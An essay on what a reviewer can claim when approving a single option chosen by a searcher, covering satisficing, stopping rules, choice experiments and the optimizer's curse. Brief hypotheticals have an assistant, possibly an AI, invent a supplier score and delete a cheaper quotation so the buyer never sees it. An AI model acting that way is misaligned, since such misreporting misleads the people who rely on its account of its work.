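# Approving decisions whose rejected alternatives a reviewer never saw

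## The reviewer's position and four meanings of approval

In many decisions, one party goes through the options and proposes one, and another approves or rejects it, usually without having seen the rest. A company's board votes on the single acquisition that its managers bring to it. A traveller confirms the flight that a booking program picked out of several hundred. Work on this arrangement is spread across decision theory, the economics of delegation, statistics, philosophy, law and, more recently, research on AI systems that search on people's behalf. Much of it bears on what the approving party can justifiably claim by saying yes.

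### One buyer, one supplier

Suppose a company making garden pumps needs 10,000 plastic housings. The buyer wants to pay less than €4.50 apiece, receive them within thirty days, and have fewer than one in a hundred defective. She asks an assistant to look for a supplier. Two days later the assistant sends her a page on one firm, which offers housings at €4.10 each with delivery in three weeks and has an overall rating of 87 out of 100. She can say yes or no. The page has no information about other offers. The assistant may have looked at three or three hundred, and she has no easy way to find out.

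The assistant is the searcher, the party that examines options and puts one forward. It could be a junior colleague, an outside agency or an AI system, and for now it doesn't matter which. The buyer is the reviewer, the party that approves or rejects the searcher's proposal. The pool is every offer the assistant could have examined, and the search width, N, is the number it examined before choosing. The rejected alternatives are the offers it examined but did not present.

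The score of 87 is the assistant's estimate of the supplier's value, based on quotations, customer reviews and whatever else it had available. The supplier's true value is how well its housings would serve the company once installed in the pumps. The estimate could be too high or too low.

Eight months later some of the housings crack, and the company's auditor asks whether the buyer should have said yes. This is ex post review, which means judging a decision afterward from what is then on record. The auditor knows far more about the supplier than the buyer did, but perhaps less about the search, since the assistant may have kept no list of the other offers. If the buyer had asked for such a list at the time, she would have known about the rejected alternatives, though not about the firms the assistant never came across.

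### Why the reviewer does not see the rest

In principle the buyer could go through every offer herself. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, the economist Herbert Simon (1978) listed what the classical model of rational choice requires: knowledge of every alternative and its consequences, certainty about how one values those consequences now and will value them later, and a single scale on which to compare them all. Hardly any real decision meets these requirements. Someone has to find the alternatives and work out where each would lead, which takes time and computation. Simon called decision-making under such limits bounded rationality. One way to cope with them is satisficing, which means searching until an option meets a set standard and then taking it.

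Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) distinguishes mathematically between the set of all alternatives open to a decision-maker and the smaller set within it that the decision-maker "considers". Simon estimated that sixteen moves of chess, eight by each side, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. By looking only for clearly winning positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each of the two middle-game positions he tried.

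The pool of options also has no fixed boundary. Simon gave students and friends a problem with a set list of choices, one of which promised either a very large profit or ruin, at odds that nobody could compute. They were extremely reluctant to stick to the list and tried to invent safer options. Simon offered this as a casual observation, and it should be weighed only as that. The buyer could also invent options, such as splitting the order between two firms or having the company mould its own housings. Somebody has to decide whether such options belong in the pool, often without realizing they are deciding, and every claim about the whole pool depends on that decision.

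Simon lists dividing a decision among specialists as one remedy for problems too large to handle whole. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) extends this reasoning to AI agents built on language models. Such an agent can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, and the paper treats this limit as the direct counterpart of a person's limited attention and memory. It concludes that designers should get reliability from the way agents are organised rather than from training each one. The comparison of limits is fair, since an agent that cannot hold every offer in view will also examine only a subset, but it is not enough on its own to support the conclusion about training.

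The result is the same for the buyer whether the assistant is a person or a program. If she repeated the whole search to check it, she would have no use for the assistant, so delegating means accepting some ignorance of the other offers.

### What drops out on the way

The buyer knows less than the assistant even about the one supplier she does see. This happens through what Simon and the organisation theorist James March called uncertainty absorption (March and Simon, 1993, *Organizations*; first edition 1958). One part of an organisation draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence, so the recipient can hardly check it.

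Say the assistant reads forty customer reviews, finds four complaints about cracked corners, decides that the firm has probably changed its plastic since, and writes down 87. The buyer gets the 87, and once she signs, the finance department gets only the words "approved supplier". Nobody has looked into the plastic again, but the doubt about it is no longer recorded in what they receive. This way of working is reasonable, because a buyer who had to read all forty reviews would be doing the assistant's job. But she now depends on the assistant for both the conclusion and how sure to be of it.

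*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same loss more exactly, in AI agents that hand work to one another. Before it acts, an agent may spread its belief over several possible actions or several readings of its instructions, but the interface to the next agent carries only one. Many different states of belief therefore produce the same output, and the next agent cannot infer the belief from the output. The paper proposes sending a measure of the uncertainty along with the result, so that the recipient can spot a risky input and ask for clarification or verify it.

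A note about the assistant's doubts would help with part of the buyer's problem. An assistant who found one outstanding firm and an assistant who was torn between five could both give their choice an 87, and the note would let her tell the two cases apart. It would help much less with offers outside the search, because an assistant who never came across a better supplier may have no doubts to report.

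Many different situations could have produced the page the buyer sees, so she can use them to test any claim she might make by approving. She can list these situations, which vary in how wide the search was and whether the rejects included a stronger offer. If a claim holds in every situation she has reason to take seriously, she can support it. If it holds in only some of them, and she cannot tell which situation she is in, she is taking the assistant's word.

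### Four claims

"Approved" can stand for at least four claims. Here x is the option the searcher puts forward, v(x) is its true value, and s is a standard.

| Claim | In words | Logical form |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | The option meets a stated standard | v(x) ≥ s |
| Best examined | No option the searcher examined was better | For every y among the N examined options, v(y) ≤ v(x) |
| Best available | No option in the pool was better, examined or not | For every y in the pool, v(y) ≤ v(x) |
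| Soundly chosen | The search and the choice followed a reasonable procedure | A property of the process that led to x; v(x) does not appear |

Calling an option acceptable is a claim about that option alone, and the buyer has it in front of her. She can get the €4.10 in writing, order a sample batch and call two of the firm's customers. Simon drew a parallel with linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under a set of linear constraints. A plan is feasible if it meets every constraint. Requiring only that the payoff exceed some amount adds one more constraint, and the planner can check that a plan meets them all without finding out whether a better plan exists.

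The standard must be one that a person can apply without looking at rivals, though, and many ordinary standards require a comparison. "A competitive price" compares an offer with others, and "value for money" usually does too. If the pump company's rules require either, the buyer who signs has made a claim about the other offers, even if her form has only a box marked "meets requirements".

"Best examined" and "best available" are each claims about every offer in a set, so one better offer in that set refutes the claim. To establish either claim, somebody has to compare the chosen offer with all the others in the set, unless there is a shortcut such as a certificate, a short proof that no better option exists, which the reviewer can check without repeating the search. The buyer has made no comparisons, and the page she was given would look the same if one of the rejected offers were better.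 By the test above, she therefore cannot support either claim from the page.

The two claims also differ in that best available does not depend on N, while best examined gets easier to satisfy as the search narrows. When N is 1, best examined is automatically true, so an assistant who looked at a single offer can honestly say it was the best one examined. A reviewer who does not know how wide the search was therefore learns little from the phrase. Best available implies best examined, because the examined offers are part of the pool, but best examined does not imply best available. Neither implies acceptable, since even the best housing on the market may crack.

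The word "best" can also mislead, because the searcher may be comparing scores while the reviewer hears a statement about value. Simon gives an example from his own work on production planning, where a company has to balance the cost of changing its output and workforce against the cost of holding stock. The exact problem was too hard to compute, so he and his colleagues assumed that all the costs were quadratic (rising with the square of the quantity), which made the best rule easy to find. That rule is optimal in the simplified model and, at most, satisfactory in the real world. Likewise, an assistant who has ranked forty offers by score can vouch that no other offer scored higher, but the ranking alone doesn't establish that none was better.

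Calling an option the best, unlike calling it acceptable, also requires an agreed way of trading one good thing against another. The buyer's standard sets separate requirements for price, delivery and defects, and a supplier either meets each one or does not. But to say that no other offer was better, she has to know whether a cheap, slow firm beats an expensive, fast one. People with authority over the same decision may not agree on the answer. In Milwaukee in 1934–5, Simon studied the city's playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran together. The two agencies seemed to agree on their objectives but quarrelled constantly over how to divide the money between physical upkeep and play supervision. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children played under adult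 guidance. Neither had any measure of what another dollar would achieve on either side. They could perhaps have agreed on a minimum for each, but it is hard to see what "the best division" would have meant to both of them.

"Soundly chosen" is a claim about a process. Simon described management science as offering "theories of how to decide rather than theories of what to decide", and the same distinction separates this claim from the other three. A careful assistant can choose a firm whose housings later crack, and the firm was still soundly chosen. How much care is reasonable depends on the stakes. Three offers may be plenty for an order worth €41,000 and far too few for a ten-year contract. To support the claim, the buyer needs to know where the assistant looked, how many offers it found, how it ranked them and why it stopped searching when it did. None of this is on the page, but the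 assistant could provide it on a second page without showing her any rival offers, though she would still be relying on the assistant's account of its own work.

### Three cases

A computer program searches for a proof of a theorem. A thousand attempts fail before one passes a proof checker, a second program that verifies that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. The mathematician who approves the result sees only the proof that passed. She can still claim that it is acceptable, which here means valid, because whether a step follows does not depend on what the search program tried earlier. Her claim requires that the checker be free of errors and that the formal statement match the theorem she had in mind.

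Less obviously, she can also claim that the proof is the best of those examined and the best available, so long as she cares only about validity. Simon discusses payoffs that take only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Nothing can beat an option that already has the higher value, as a valid proof does. He points out that a chess player who finds a forced mate, a line that wins whatever the opponent does, generally plays it without worrying whether some other move also forces mate. But if the mathematician wants a short proof, or one that explains why the theorem holds, there are more than two grades of success and, like the buyer, she may not have seen the best option. She can't tell from the proof whether the search was sound, since the program may have been guessing blindly, but she doesn't need to know that to establish that the proof is valid.

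The second reviewer is a hiring manager. A recruiter proposes one candidate for an accounting job and does not disclose the shortlist. The manager can interview the candidate, set a test and talk to former employers. These checks can support the claim that the candidate is acceptable, although they leave far more room for error than a proof checker does. They cannot support the claim that the candidate is the best examined, because the interview would have gone the same way if the recruiter had already dropped a stronger applicant. Even the recruiter cannot establish that the candidate is the best available, because the pool includes people who never applied.

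The manager can judge whether the accountant was soundly chosen by asking where the recruiter advertised, how many people applied, and whether the recruiter settled on the criteria before reading the applications. A recruiter who threw out every applicant over fifty may still put forward an able accountant, so a manager who has tested only ability has no grounds for approving the search.

The distortion need not be deliberate, either. Simon recalls a study he did with a colleague, Dearborn, in which businessmen read a casebook description of a company and identified its main problems. Sales and accounting executives picked out a sales problem, and manufacturing executives a problem of internal organisation. If experience can shape how people read the same few pages, it can presumably shape a shortlist too, and the recruiter would not think to mention it.

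In the housings example, suppose that the assistant copied the first firm from a trade directory and made up its score of 87. By luck, that firm meets all the buyer's requirements and is the best in the pool. The supplier is then acceptable, the best available and, trivially, because N was 1, the best examined, but it was not soundly chosen. If the buyer checks the price, the delivery date and a sample batch herself, she can support the claim that the supplier is acceptable, because her checks don't depend on the invented score. She has no grounds for claiming that it is the best available or the best examined, even though both claims are true. If she vouches for the search, she is wrong, and she couldn't have found this out from the page, because an invented 87 looks the same as an honest one.

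An auditor who later finds the housings holding up well has some evidence that the assistant searched carefully, because careful searchers find good suppliers more often than careless ones do. The strength of that evidence depends on the pool of suppliers. If nine in ten firms in the directory would have made decent housings, then copying out the first name succeeds nine times in ten, and the auditor has learned almost nothing about how the assistant chose.

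## Satisficing: judging an option good enough without seeing its rivals

The buyer of pump housings can check that a supplier meets her requirements, so she can call it acceptable without seeing the other offers. But somebody had to choose those requirements, and a limit of €4.50 apiece is too high if most firms charge €3 and impossible to meet if none charges less than €5. The theory of satisficing is largely about where such standards come from and when it makes sense to stop searching once an option meets them.

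### Simon's model of search

In his 1955 paper, Simon imagines a man selling his house who decides that $15,000 will do. The seller treats any price below that as unsatisfactory and doesn't rank the prices above it. Psychologists call this threshold an aspiration level. He has to answer each offer before he sees the next, and he takes the first one that reaches his level.

Simon considers the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even if both prices are very satisfactory. He answers first that the seller may never face that choice, because he has no other offer when the $16,000 one arrives. Simon also suggests that grading prices only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory may be a fair approximation when money beyond a certain point adds little to the seller's satisfaction.

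The aspiration level rises when the searcher finds satisfactory options easily and falls when they are hard to find, so a searcher who keeps failing will eventually find something satisfactory. A searcher can also respond to failure by keeping the standard and searching more widely, and Simon calls searchers more persistent the more they do this. The buyer therefore learns little from "meets our standard" if the assistant was free to lower the standard after twenty bad offers. She should set the standard herself, or at least find out what it was when the search ended.

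A searcher can also set a separate level for each attribute, as the buyer does for price, delivery and defects. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, a survey of more than sixty years of research, point out that the searcher then doesn't have to put the attributes on one scale. The drawback is that a firm charging €3.20 with delivery in thirty-one days fails the buyer's test, though she might well have preferred it to the firm she chose.

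Once the buyer has fixed the levels she will accept, she can judge an option on its own. A housing that meets those levels today will still meet them if ten better suppliers enter the market tomorrow.

### How the other offers come back in

The unseen options do affect whether the standard is set at the right level. Suppose the searcher examines options one at a time, and each examination reduces the searcher's payoff by c, measured in the same units as the options' value. The searcher knows how values are distributed across the pool, but not the value of any particular option before examining it, and can go back to any option already examined. The best one so far is worth r.

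One more look turns up an option worth X. If X is no better than r, the searcher keeps what it has and gains nothing. If X is better, the gain is X − r. The average gain from the look is therefore E[max(X − r, 0)], where E means the average over all the values X might take. The look is worth its cost if this average is greater than c, so the searcher should stop once it holds an option at or above the level r that solves

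c = E[max(X − r, 0)]

Planning several looks ahead does no better than comparing stopping now with looking exactly once more. The economist Mark Dean shows this in *Bounded Rationality Lecture 1* by working backward from the end of the search. With one option left, the searcher only has to make that comparison. With two left, a searcher whose best option so far is worth less than r should go on, because looking once and then stopping already beats stopping now. A searcher whose best option is worth more than r should stop. It would stop after the next look whatever it found, since its best option can only improve, so a plan for two looks amounts to a plan for one, which isn't worthwhile. The same reasoning applies to any larger number of options. So satisficing with a fixed level, which Simon offered as a description of how people with limited powers choose, is also the optimal policy under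 these assumptions.

Suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The next option beats r with probability 1 − r, and when it does, the average gain is half the distance from r to 1, or (1 − r)/2. Multiplying the two gives c = (1 − r)²/2, so r = 1 − √(2c). The table gives r for a high value of c and for one a hundredth as large, in a pool large enough not to run out.

| Cost of one look, c | Stopping level, r | Average number of looks | Average value of the option taken | Average total cost of looking |
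|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

In each row, the value of the option taken minus the cost of looking equals the stopping level. Simon found the same relation in the appendix to his paper, where the seller's best acceptance price on any day is the amount he can expect to get by refusing that day's offers and continuing sensibly. The stopping level is the value of continuing the search, and in that sense it already includes the unseen options.

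Suppose the worst supplier is worth nothing to the pump company and the best is worth €10,000. If a member of staff vets each firm by hand at €200 a time, c is 0.02. If a program does it for €2, c is 0.0002. The reviewer is asked to approve a supplier worth €8,500, or 0.85 on the scale. Vetting one more firm would improve on it by €112.50 on average. That is less than the €200 for a manual check but far more than the €2 for the program, so the supplier is good enough if staff do the search but not if the program does. Cheaper search therefore raises the standard a reviewer should apply. If she keeps a threshold that made sense when vetting each firm took half a day, she will approve options she ought to send back.

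The stopping level also depends on how much the options differ. Suppose the values run only from 0.4 to 0.6, with the same average of 0.5. If each look takes 0.02 off the final value, the stopping level falls from 0.80 to about 0.51, because looking further gains little. An offer worth 0.55 is then good enough, though it would have been far too low in the more varied market.

The search width N appears nowhere in the formula. Money already spent on looking is gone, so the case for one more look is the same after three offers as after three hundred. If the buyer knows the spread of values, the cost of a look and the true value of the supplier in front of her, she can decide whether to send the assistant back without asking how many firms it examined. (She usually has a score instead of the true value, and then N matters a great deal.)

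She does need to know whether any offers are left. With only ten suppliers, the chance that any of them reaches 0.98 is about 18 percent, and the best of the ten will be worth about 0.91 on average. Once the assistant has seen all ten, it should go back to the best of them, because a buyer who insisted on 0.98 would be asking it to keep searching with no offers left.

Some standards don't depend on the cost of search. A pump housing has to withstand the pressure inside the pump, and that pressure stays the same when quotations become cheaper. "Good enough" can mean either that an option will do its job or that it makes sense to stop searching there, and a housing can do its job even when it is still worth looking for a better one.

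A reviewer can sometimes learn the spread of values without seeing the rival offers. *Order-k Rationality* (Barberà, de Clippel and colleagues, 2019) mentions websites that report the range of prices other customers paid for a car or a contractor. This information helps her set a standard without identifying any rejected alternative. Often no such information is available. Simon conceded that his seller would need "virtually complete information" about the probabilities of future offers to compute the best price. A more realistic seller starts with a high price, watches what offers come in, and adjusts.

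Artinger and colleagues distinguish risk from uncertainty. Under risk, where the possibilities and their probabilities are known, optimization sets the benchmark and satisficing can fall short of it. Under uncertainty, where nobody can list everything that might happen, there is no best level to compute, and they argue that simple satisficing strategies can outperform more complex ones. Buying housings from firms that might go bankrupt or change their plastic involves a good deal of uncertainty, so the formula is probably more useful to the buyer for showing which way her standard should move than for setting its exact value.

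### Choosing among sums

*Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) tested whether people search in this way. Each option was a sum of money written out in words, such as "four plus eight minus four", so that its value was indisputable but took effort to work out. Options contained either three or seven additions and subtractions, and each screen showed 10, 20 or 40 options. Most sums came to a few dollars and a small number came to much more, and the students saw a graph of the distribution beforehand. In the first experiment, 22 undergraduates at New York University made 657 choices with no time limit. They received the value of the options they had chosen in two randomly drawn rounds.

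The students missed the best option in almost 38 percent of rounds and gave up an average of $3.12, about 17 percent of what they could have had.

| Options on screen | Operations in each | Rounds in which students missed the best option | Average loss | Estimated stopping level (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% | $0.41 | $9.54 |
| 10 | 7 | 24% | $1.69 | $6.36 |
| 20 | 3 | 22% | $1.10 | $11.18 |
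| 20 | 7 | 56% | $4.00 | $9.95 |
| 40 | 3 | 29% | $2.30 | $15.54 |
| 40 | 7 | 65% | $7.12 | $10.84 |

A student who stops early may be acting sensibly, though Caplin and colleagues call these misses failures. Doing forty long sums is tedious, and the next one will probably be worth less than the one already found. Still, the results give a reviewer reason to be wary of any claim that an option is the best available. These students had every option in front of them, as much time as they wanted and their own money at stake, and they still missed the best of forty long sums about two times in three.

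The stopping levels come from a second experiment, with 76 students, that tracked how each choice developed. Students could change their selected option at any time during a round, and the computer counted whichever one was selected at a random moment they did not know in advance. They therefore did best by keeping the best option found so far selected, so the sequence of selections recorded their search. Almost 70 percent of the students moved to a higher-valued option in over nine out of ten of their switches, as they would if they were working out one sum at a time and keeping the best. They also tended to continue searching when their selected option was below a certain value and to stop when it was above that value. About 86 percent of these decisions for the short sums and 78 percent for the long ones fit a single stopping level for each type of screen, compared with 50 percent if students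 stopped at random.

Two other explanations fitted less well. One was that students searched for a fixed time, but those who found a good option early stopped quickly instead of continuing. The other was that they examined every option and made mistakes in arithmetic, but the mistakes would have had to be very large. Even then, according to Dean's lecture, a model fitted on that assumption predicted that students would miss the best of forty long sums 44 percent of the time, while in the second experiment they missed it 81 percent of the time.

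Students' behavior only partly matched the optimal rule. Their stopping level fell when longer sums made each option harder to check, as the formula predicts. But it rose with the number of options on the screen, which the formula does not predict. In the second experiment, the later a switch came, the less likely it was to count, so students should have lowered their level as a round went on, but Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that they did. They suggest that people may satisfice because, as Simon argued, it is a rule of thumb that works tolerably well in many settings. The estimates also assume that everyone facing the same type of screen had the same level, apart from some noise, and a few students fitted the pattern very badly.

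Where a satisficer starts searching can also affect which good-enough option it finds. About half the students in the second experiment worked down the screen from the top, and they did worse when the best option was near the bottom.

### What a final choice reveals

Caplin and colleagues needed the intermediate selections because they could have learned very little from final choices alone. Dean explains why. Suppose an observer sees which suppliers the buyer's assistant chooses from a known list, but not how it chooses them. If the assistant always reads the list in the same order and takes the first adequate firm, its choices will be as consistent as those of someone who compares every firm and has clear preferences among them, so the observer could easily mistake the reading order for a ranking. If the order changes between occasions and the observer can't see it, any choice is compatible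 with satisficing, because the chosen firm might have been the first adequate one the assistant came to.

Barberà and colleagues define the problem more precisely using a weaker notion of rationality. A person's choices are order-k rational if some ranking of the options places every choice among the top k on offer. When k is 1, this is ordinary maximizing. They let k vary with the set of options and prove that three quite different procedures lead to the same pattern of final choices. With ten offers and k equal to 3, the procedures are as follows.

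- The chooser examines at least eight of the ten offers and takes the best. At worst, the two it missed were both better, so its choice is in the top three.
- The chooser takes the first offer it meets that belongs to the top three, having some idea in advance of what the top three look like.
- The chooser examines seven offers without committing itself, then takes the next one that beats all seven. If none does, it goes back to the best of the seven, which must then be the best of all ten.

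Someone who sees only the final choices cannot tell these three apart. A chooser who compares all ten offers and takes the best also fits the pattern, since the best offer is in the top three. An observer who knew the true ranking could rule out perfect maximizing if the choice ranked third, but could rule out nothing if it ranked first.

A long record of choices helps more. Barberà and colleagues show how to test whether a set of choices fits a given k, so an observer can find the smallest k that fits and learn, say, that the choices are consistent with always picking from the top tenth. But the test requires knowing which options were on offer each time, and the buyer doesn't know that.

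Researchers who want to detect satisficing in ordinary choice data usually have to assume the order in which people searched. Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus (2022), in *A simple satisficing model*, say that their model works best when that order is known, and that earlier work had to assume people read from left to right. They also cite evidence that some people keep looking after finding a satisfactory option, perhaps to reassure themselves that it was a good choice. So even if the buyer learns that the assistant went on to examine thirty more firms, she can't be sure it was trying to find the best one.

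### Is it rational to take less than the best?

So far the satisficer has stopped because looking further takes time or effort. Philosophers have argued about a harder case, in which the person knows of a better option and could have it at no extra effort. In a 1984 symposium, Michael Slote defended taking less even then, on the grounds that a person can be content with what they have. Someone offered a free afternoon snack might turn it down because they are fine as they are, even though they might enjoy it. Slote held that "I have enough" can be a reason in its own right, separate from any worry that more would bring trouble, weight gain or regret. If so, someone can rationally choose an option while knowing that another is better for them.

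Philip Pettit, replying in the same symposium, accepted that a policy of settling for enough can be sensible when it saves effort, but denied that it justifies choosing the worse of two options that are both in view. He argued that judging one option better, all things considered, means having a reason to choose it over the other. That judgement already accounts for effort, risk and peace of mind, so nothing is left to support the worse option, and anyone who chooses it acts against their own reasons. The disagreement is over whether having enough is a further reason or is already part of the judgement of what is better.

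Slote's best cases are about a person's own good, and they are much less convincing when someone chooses for somebody else. I may settle for less for myself, but an assistant who turns down a cheaper supplier because the more expensive one is "enough" is settling for the buyer and spending her money.

The dispute then moved into ethics. Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends on how good its outcome is. In the satisficing version, an act is right if its outcome is good enough. In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) examined several formulations of this version and argued that they all share a fatal defect.

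1. On a satisficing view, an act is permissible if its outcome reaches a certain level of goodness.
2. Sometimes a better outcome is about to happen, and a person can step in and replace it with a worse one that still reaches the level.
3. The view therefore permits the person to step in, even when doing so benefits nobody.
4. No acceptable moral view permits that.

For example, two quotations for the housings have come in, identical except that one is for €4.10 and the other for €3.70. The cheaper one is about to go to the buyer automatically, but the assistant deletes it, so the buyer receives the other. That price is still under her limit of €4.50, and if meeting the limit were all that mattered, the assistant would have done nothing wrong.

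Some defenders of satisficing allow less than the best only when the best would demand a personal sacrifice. Bradley argues that this fails too. Richard Yetter Chappell later proposed limiting how much willpower a situation can require of people, while requiring them to do as much good as they can with whatever effort they do make. Slater, in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, argues that this repair also fails. Even if Chappell's idea fails as a moral theory, it suits searching fairly well. An assistant may reasonably limit the time it spends looking, but it should still hand over the best offer it found in that time.

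In Simon's model, a house seller who receives several offers on the same day takes the highest of those above his price. He satisfices when deciding whether to wait for tomorrow's offers, but maximizes over the ones he has. Artinger and colleagues note that Simon later thought "best so far" summed up his idea better than "good enough". Bradley's objection applies to satisficing as a rule for choosing between known options, but not to satisficing as a rule for ending a search. The reason to stop searching is that the next look costs c and will probably find nothing better. That reason cannot justify passing over an option already found, because considering it requires no further look.

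### When the searcher may have had a better option in hand

Suppose examining each offer costs 0.02, so an assistant should stop once it finds one worth at least 0.80. One assistant examines offers worth 0.40, 0.72 and 0.85, then stops and sends the buyer the last one. Another examines offers worth 0.40, 0.85 and 0.93 and sends the one worth 0.85. The buyer gets the same page from both, so he or she can't tell that the second assistant passed over a better offer.

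She can call the supplier acceptable in either case, but only the first assistant chose it soundly, because the second gave up 0.08 for nothing. Her approval could be reasonable in both cases. She doesn't have the offer worth 0.93, and as far as she knows, another look for a better supplier wouldn't be worthwhile. So a reviewer can satisfice correctly on a proposal that the searcher should never have made.

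Asking the assistant about the other offers takes less effort than reviewing them, though. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that the assistant has an offer worth €800 more to the company, then asking "Did you find anything you thought was better?" is worth up to €80 to her, provided the assistant answers truthfully. An assistant on commission from one of the suppliers may not answer truthfully, so that case would need different safeguards.

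She could learn even more from knowing the assistant's rule. If the assistant takes the first offer that reaches a fixed level, every offer it rejected was below that level, and the one she sees is the best it examined. She can support that claim without seeing the rejected offers if she has good reason to believe the assistant followed the rule.

The inference fails if the level changed during the search. An assistant that starts at 0.95 may turn down an offer worth 0.90, lower its level to 0.80 and then accept an offer worth 0.83. If the earlier offer is still open, the assistant should go back to it. The inference also fails when each attribute has its own limit, since the firm at €3.20 that missed the delivery date by a day may have been the better buy.

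It also fails when offers arrive all at once. A booking program that retrieves and ranks three hundred flights in a single query has no first adequate flight to stop at. It has already evaluated all three hundred by the time it chooses, so the effort of searching can't justify recommending any flight but the one it rates highest. But a program can sometimes retrieve options without examining them. The students in the experiment had forty sums on the screen from the start, but a sum they hadn't worked out was no more use to them than one they had never seen. So the buyer should ask how many offers the assistant evaluated, which may be far fewer than the number it retrieved.

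## What a high score means after a search of unknown width

The buyer knows the supplier scored 87 out of 100 but doesn't know its true value. The assistant chose this supplier because no other scored higher, and the highest of many scores is usually higher than the true value, even when the assistant scores every supplier honestly.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the errors in the assistant's scores average zero across all the firms it examines. A firm whose score is too high is more likely to come out on top than an equally good firm whose score is too low, so the winners' scores are too high on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, three options are each worth exactly zero, and the scoring errors have a standard deviation of 1 (a measure of how far values typically lie from their average). The highest of the three scores averages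 0.85, so anyone who picks that option and believes its score will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average. With thirty such options, the figure would be about 2.

Smith and Winkler cite an article by Harrison and March, *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises* (1984), on the gap between what decision-makers expect and what they get. Choosing by score leads to some disappointment in itself, so if an auditor finds that the company's suppliers have on average turned out worse than their scores, that alone is not evidence that the assistant was careless or dishonest.

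The curse is weaker when the options' true values are far apart. Suppose two firms are scored with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. If the firms are equally good, the winner's score is too high by 0.56 on average. If their true values are 3 apart, the better firm nearly always wins, and the winner's score is too high by only 0.06 on average. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected some figures from one of their simulations, but the same pattern held.

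A simple case shows the effect of search width. Suppose suppliers' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scoring errors follow the same distribution, independently of the values and of one another. A score is the sum of the two, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54 when N is 10, 2.51 when it is 100 and 3.24 when it is 1,000. Multiplying by 1.41 gives the winner's average score. Values and errors vary equally, so each contributes half of that score on average.

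| Search width, N | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value (the average overstatement is the same) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

When a buyer searches a thousand firms instead of ten, the best-scoring firm is worth about twice as much on average, but its score is also too high by about twice as much. A buyer who takes scores at face value will therefore get a better firm from the wider search but be more disappointed with it.

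A reviewer can claim less about a high-scoring supplier when she doesn't know how many others the assistant considered. Suppose she requires a true value of at least 3, and the assistant presents a firm that scored 3.5. The chance that the firm meets her standard is only about 4 percent, even though its score is above 3.

### Halving the score, whatever N is

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the score as evidence and combine it with what the reviewer believed beforehand, which statisticians call her prior. They describe this as "disciplined skepticism". In the normal case the formula is short. If true values have mean m and variance τ² (the square of the standard deviation), and the errors have variance σ², then

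estimated value = m + (score − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With m = 0 and both variances equal to 1, the buyer should halve the score. For the pump housings, suppose suppliers' true ratings average 60, and that both the ratings and the assistant's errors have a standard deviation of 8 points. The firm's score of 87 is 27 points above average, and half of that is 13.5, so the buyer should expect a true rating of about 73.5. If she needs a true rating of at least 70, the firm has about a 73 percent chance of qualifying.

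N does not appear in the formula. Most people would probably expect the best of a thousand to need a larger correction than the best of ten, since the assistant had so many more chances to find a lucky score. But consider what the buyer would learn from being told that the firm won, and out of how many. Whether it won depends on its own score and on the other firms' scores. She already has its own score, and the others carry no information about this firm, because the values and errors are all independent. Once she has the 87, then, neither the win nor the width of the search should change her estimate. (If the page gave no score and simply called the firm the best-scoring of N, a larger N would be good news about its value.)

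The statistician Philip Dawid drew attention to this in 1994. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, calls it a paradox only because it clashes with ordinary statistical practice and probably with many people's intuition. Senn illustrates it with a simulation of drug testing. The drugs' true effects have a variance of 1 and the measurement errors a variance of 4, so the formula multiplies each measured effect by 0.2. Senn generated a thousand groups of ten drugs, then took one drug at random from each of half the groups and the drug with the highest measured effect from each of the others. As expected, the winners had higher measurements than the random picks. But the line relating true effect to measured effect had almost the same slope for both, 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners. For a given measurement, the expected true effect did not depend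 on how the drug had been picked.

The buyer could instead use N by subtracting the average overstatement for a search of that width, which is 1.1 for ten firms and 2.3 for a thousand. A firm that scored 3.5 would then be worth 2.4 if it was the best of ten and 1.2 if it was the best of a thousand. This correction is wrong for this particular firm, although it is right on average over all searches of a given width, which is the frequentist standard for judging a method. A winning score of 3.5 is unusually high for a search of ten, and some of the excess is probably luck that a fixed subtraction of 1.1 doesn't remove. Halving the score gives 1.75 in both cases, which is the right average for firms that score 3.5.

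The buyer can rely on halving only if suppliers come from the distribution she assumes. *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025) makes a similar point about clinical trials that are changed in response to early results. If the true effects follow the prior, the probabilities a Bayesian analysis assigns match how often those effects occur.

### When the prior is wrong or uncertain

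The buyer probably can't know the distribution that precisely. Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, observes that anyone who adopts even a vague normal prior is claiming to know the entire distribution of true effects. Establishing it from data would take dozens of true effects, perhaps thousands. A company that has used thirty suppliers and measured the quality of twelve has far too few.

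*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that a correction based on the wrong prior leaves some bias, which grows with the number of alternatives searched. Suppose suppliers' true values have a standard deviation of 0.5, but the buyer believes it is 1, so she multiplies the scores by 0.5 instead of 0.2. She still overrates the winner by about 0.5 on average after a search of ten firms, and by about 1.1 after a search of a thousand. The error grows because wider searches produce more extreme scores, and the same mistake in the multiplier has a larger effect on a more extreme score.

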